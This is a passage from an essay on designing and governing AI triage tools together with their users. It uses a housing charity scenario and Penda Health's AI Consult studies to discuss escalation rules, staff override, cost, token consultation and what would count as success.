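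The group also writes escalation rules that do not depend on the model. Any message that mentions bailiffs or changed locks, or includes a photograph, goes straight to an adviser. These cases use up some of the 150 calls, so the group must count them before settling on the middle setting.

Staff at the charity then rehearse a bad day, a Monday after a public holiday with twice the usual messages, one adviser ill, and the model offline from ten o'clock. The rehearsal includes messages in which somebody else plays down the danger, such as "my landlord says it's just a formality". Hua and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health often gave less urgent advice in borderline cases when family or friends made light of the symptoms, and a housing tool might have the same weakness.

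Any adviser can switch the sorting off without permission, and the charity then goes back to reading messages in the order they arrive. Advisers can use this power in practice only if the charity has enough staff to work that way for a few days and does not hold the decision against them. A tenant can ask for a person at any point.

After launch, the group meets whenever the charity misses an eviction date. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Xu, 2026) recommends keeping a record of what the model wrote and what staff changed, along with a clear route for complaints and corrections. Yang and Xu have not tested their conceptual framework. Penda's safety reviews are a more practical example, because reviewers checked whether the tool had given a warning, whether the officer could have seen it, and whether acting on it would have helped. In one case, an infant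 with low oxygen died although AI Consult had produced several red alerts. This was in the early weeks, when officers could not reliably see the alerts, so a better model would have made no difference.

### Cost and influence

Seven people who attend six two-hour meetings spend 84 hours between them, a little over two weeks of one person's work. That is reasonable for a tool that could lead to someone losing their home, but excessive for one that only formats letters. Supporting the tool takes more resources than the meetings do. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had its own quality and technology teams, which most charities do not have. GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient in the randomised trial, but that figure excludes the work of the people who made it useful. Several charities could share a tool and a set of test messages, provided each still set the threshold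 for its own staff.

An organisation can hold meetings, ignore what people say in them, and then use their attendance as evidence of their approval. Mona Sloane and colleagues' paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* warns about this kind of token consultation. One sign of it is that people are consulted too late. Utah's medical board, for example, heard about the prescription pilot only after it had started. Another sign is that nothing changes in response. The charity could publish what the group asked for, which requests it refused and why, so that an outsider can check whether the group had any influence. Penda's officers clearly had some, since their complaints changed the thresholds, but patients appear in the study mainly as people Penda telephoned afterwards.

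Involving a profession in a tool's design makes it easier for that profession to shape the tool around its own convenience. When AI Consult gave too many red alerts about missing history, Korom and colleagues accepted that the missing items were "not unreasonable" to ask for. Penda loosened the threshold because acting on every alert would have changed the officers' way of working too much. Penda was probably right, because officers who are swamped by alerts ignore all of them. But a panel made up only of officers could use the same reasoning to drop any alert that is tedious. Patients would have a reason to ask what the unasked questions might have revealed, and an outside clinician could help them judge the answer.

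Patients and staff can also be wrong about risk. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients were less likely to go elsewhere for care if their officer had prescribed an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if every medicine was appropriate (12.3%). They may have been happier to leave with the drug they expected. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the randomised trial. They rated more than 90% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 716 cases.

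These findings are a good reason not to settle questions of fact by a vote. But the charity's former clients have authority when they say that false reassurance is worse than a wasted call, because they are describing how each error harms them. A workable rule is to use tests to measure how often each error occurs, let the group choose between the options that the tests leave open, and keep a minimum standard that the group cannot overrule, such as the charity's legal duties to its clients.

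### What would count as success

Critics complain that "sociotechnical" is too vague to be useful, and Chen and Metcalf partly agree. They say that policymakers and companies often leave the word undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss problems they don't want to deal with. They insist that the word names an empirical method and is not a synonym for "messy" or "ethical". If so, supporters of the method should be able to say in advance what result would prove them wrong. The charity could count the process as a success if the share of urgent tenants who speak to an adviser within a day rises from 70% to 90% in six months, and as a failure if it stays at 70%, even if everyone enjoyed the meetings.

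Nobody has yet shown in a controlled comparison that designing a language model tool with its users improves outcomes. The Oxford trial and the Kenyan studies are good evidence that the people and routines around a model matter a great deal, and Penda's changes are good evidence that staff notice problems that developers miss. It is still an inference that participation leads to better results for patients or clients. A network of 40 advice offices could test this by giving every office the same model, letting 20 set it up with staff and clients, having the supplier set it up in the other 20, and counting missed deadlines in each group. Tools designed with users can be trialled. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial of a primary care chatbot that its makers designed with a community, but measuring the effect of participation requires a comparison with the same chatbot designed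 without the community.

The argument from legitimacy does not depend on that trial. A tenant who may lose her home because of a threshold has a claim to be heard about it even if her views don't change the error rate, just as a defendant has a right to speak even if the verdict would be the same. That claim belongs to the people who are harmed by the errors. Penda's process has the best evidence of practical benefit, but it does little to meet the claim because it gave most of the influence to staff.

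Local groups also cannot set the general limits on risk. A tenant in one city has no realistic way to join the committees that draft the AI Act's standards. During the negotiations on the Act, committees of the European Parliament proposed that the standards also take account of the "democratic and sociotechnical aspects" of AI systems. According to Chen and Metcalf, the proposal failed and the final text focuses on technical standards. Patients' organisations and tenants' unions would have to speak for the people affected when standards are drafted, and they would need money and technical advice to argue on equal terms with the companies that sell the tools.
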